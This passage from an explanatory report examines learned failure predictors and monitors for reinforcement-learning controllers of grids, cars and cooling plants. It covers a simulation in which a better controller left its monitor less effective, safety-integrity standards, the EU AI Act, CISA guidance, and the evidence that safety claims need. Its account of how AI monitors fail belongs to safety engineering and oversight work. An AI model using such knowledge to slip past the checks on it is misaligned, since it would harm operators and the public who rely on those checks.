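| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, further training cut the controller's own crashes by 26% but raised the crashes of the complete car by 18%. The controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could also prevent, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would work as well with version 5 of the controller as it had in tests with version 2 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

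The simulated car was far too unsafe for practical use, since even the best version crashed about once every three kilometres on its own. Terrosi and colleagues say that their numbers don't carry over to real vehicles and that they can't tell how common the effect is. The replay method also let the monitor prevent crashes but not cause them. Still, the experiment shows that such a reversal can happen. The two systems had different sensors, so it also shows that separate sensors don't remove the dependence.

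Marot and colleagues' grid experiment suggests the same thing, since their alarm rules caught fewer failures of the more capable controller. It doesn't show a reversal, because neither controller completed a scenario.

An engineer can use the formula to calculate how much loss is tolerable. In ordinary traffic, F fell by 42% between the two versions, so the share of crashes not prevented could have risen from 24% to 41% before the car became less safe. It rose to 43%, so the car did become less safe. A grid operator can make the same comparison for each update, but only by testing the new controller and the predictor together.

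### What functional-safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. For a failure predictor together with its response, that probability is 1 − w·h.

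The table gives the four grades, called safety integrity levels (SIL), for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. The last column applies the earlier arithmetic and is not part of the standards.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Successes in a row needed to show the upper limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
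| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, begins at the tenfold reduction discussed above. A system that prevents half the failures has a probability of failure on demand of 0.5, five times the SIL 1 limit. LightGBM missed about 20% of failures, so it would not reach SIL 1 even if staff handled every warning perfectly.

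An operator can't claim a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508 from test results alone. The standard also requires a controlled development process in which engineers can trace each part of the software to a written requirement, and a trained network has no parts they can trace this way. The 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults, with a rating of "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above.

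IEC 61511 also requires the safety system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Engineers have to consider common causes of failure, such as shared sensors and power supplies. An operator can claim a risk reduction factor of at most ten for a protective function inside the ordinary control system. This limit would apply to a predictor that runs on the RL controller's computer and reads its sensors, whatever its test results.

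Power transmission operators plan for the loss of a line under the N-1 standard and don't normally assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a control room's advice. The SIL bands are still useful for judging how far a predictor is from what engineers in other industries accept as protection.

International committees are working on rules that would cover learned systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. A learned predictor that triggers a fallback is of the first kind, and a temperature trip on an RL-controlled cooling plant is of the second. As the certification company Nemko explains, the document is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no mandatory requirements.

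Its planned successor is a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC's proposal, the part on guidance covers the same uses of AI, and BSI, the British standards body, notes that it includes material specific to machine learning. ISO/IEC's timetable shows that the part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the requirements are final, an operator who wants to certify a learned predictor has to agree on the terms with an assessor case by case.

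### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A predictor that triggers a fallback fits this description well, arguably better than the RL controller does. The controller could still qualify, because the Act's definition also includes components whose malfunction endangers people or property. It is less clear whether a predictor that only displays advice qualifies, and an operator would need a lawyer's view.

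Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, make it keep logs, state its accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee and override it. Article 15 also requires robustness and cybersecurity. These duties do not exclude a learned monitor or set a maximum miss rate. Suppliers of critical-infrastructure systems may assess their own compliance. Tjhay and colleagues note that the Act requires robustness without detailing how to measure it, and that the relevant international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, applies mainly to classification and regression and lacks performance measures. The standard's limited scope is a smaller problem for a failure predictor, which is usually a classifier, than for the controller.

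These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category under an amending law that entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The most practical official text is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency, CISA. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and warns that problems with such control can escalate before staff notice.

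Several of its recommendations could serve as a specification for a failure predictor. Operators should know the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate results, how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. They should set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system, and plan how to bypass the AI. In a hypothetical example about predicting generator breakdowns, the agencies require false alarms to be rare, come with context and give staff an action to take.

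CISA and its partners allow operators to add learned monitoring, and they expect that safety thresholds could shift from fixed values to anomaly detection as an operator gains experience. But they say that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, that it may not meet the safety standards of these industries, and that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. An operator could follow all of this guidance by using a learned predictor to advise staff and keeping fixed limits that don't depend on the predictor.

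### More safety or more autonomy

If a controller is going to run anyway, a predictor that prevents half its failures is well worth having, even though it would not reach SIL 1. The operator would still have to accept the other half until a better predictor is available. A predictor that only shows advice is also easy to try.

Operators may take more risk once they have a failure predictor, and the added risk can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a controller runs a grid unattended for four hours a night. Managers add a predictor that warns of 62.5% of failures, and staff handle 80% of the warnings successfully, which halves the failure rate. If managers then extend the unattended period to twelve hours, the grid has 50% more failures than before. The staff also get less practice, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills they need when it fails. If they handle only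 60% of the warnings, the predictor prevents just 37.5% of failures, and the total is almost 90% higher than at the start.

Managers could reasonably accept more failures in return for larger savings, particularly in a cooling plant where a failure only warms some servers. But they would have to know they were making this trade, and a dashboard that reports "failure rate down 50%" would not show it. Google's move from advice to direct control shows that there is pressure to give controllers more autonomy even without a predictor. It is safer to decide how long the controller may run unattended as if the predictor didn't exist, and to revise that decision only after testing the whole system with the predictor in place.

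### Three claims and the evidence for them

The easiest claim for an operator to support is that the predictor gives staff extra warnings and that they don't rely on it. The operator needs to know how often the predictor fails to warn staff early enough to act, measured on scenarios that weren't used to develop it. It also needs the number of false alarms per day, measured in a trial on the real plant with the warnings hidden from staff. Finally, it has to check whether staff with the predictor handle the failures it misses worse than staff without it, because if they do, they are relying on it. The published grid studies provide some of this evidence, but none of them tested a predictor with staff.

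An operator might claim that, with a particular fallback, the predictor prevents more than half the failures of one version of the controller in the operator's simulator. To support this claim, the operator has to run the controller alone until it has failed in, say, 100 independent scenarios, and then repeat those scenarios with the predictor and fallback active. If at least 59 of the 100 no longer fail, the claim holds with 95% confidence. The operator must also repeat a large sample of the scenarios that the controller completed alone, and count any that now fail because of a needless handover. If people carry out the fallback, they have to take part in the test. The claim expires when anyone changes the controller, the predictor or the fallback. Applying it to the real grid requires a separate argument that the simulator produces the failures that matter.

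An operator might claim that the grid can run unattended because the controller and its safeguards together will fail less than once in 100 years. If the controller alone fails once a year, the safeguards have to prevent more than 99% of its failures. Showing this takes 299 representative failures in a row, all warned of and all handled, with this version of the controller. Needless interventions must also almost never cause harm. At six a day, there would be 219,000 of them in 100 years, and a single resulting blackout would use up the entire allowance. Faults in shared sensors and kinds of failure that the simulator leaves out count toward the same allowance. None of the grid predictors has this evidence. An operator who needs to make the claim should base it on verified limits and a verified backup, if the plant has a state in which it can safely wait, and assume in the calculation that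 the learned predictor prevents no failures.
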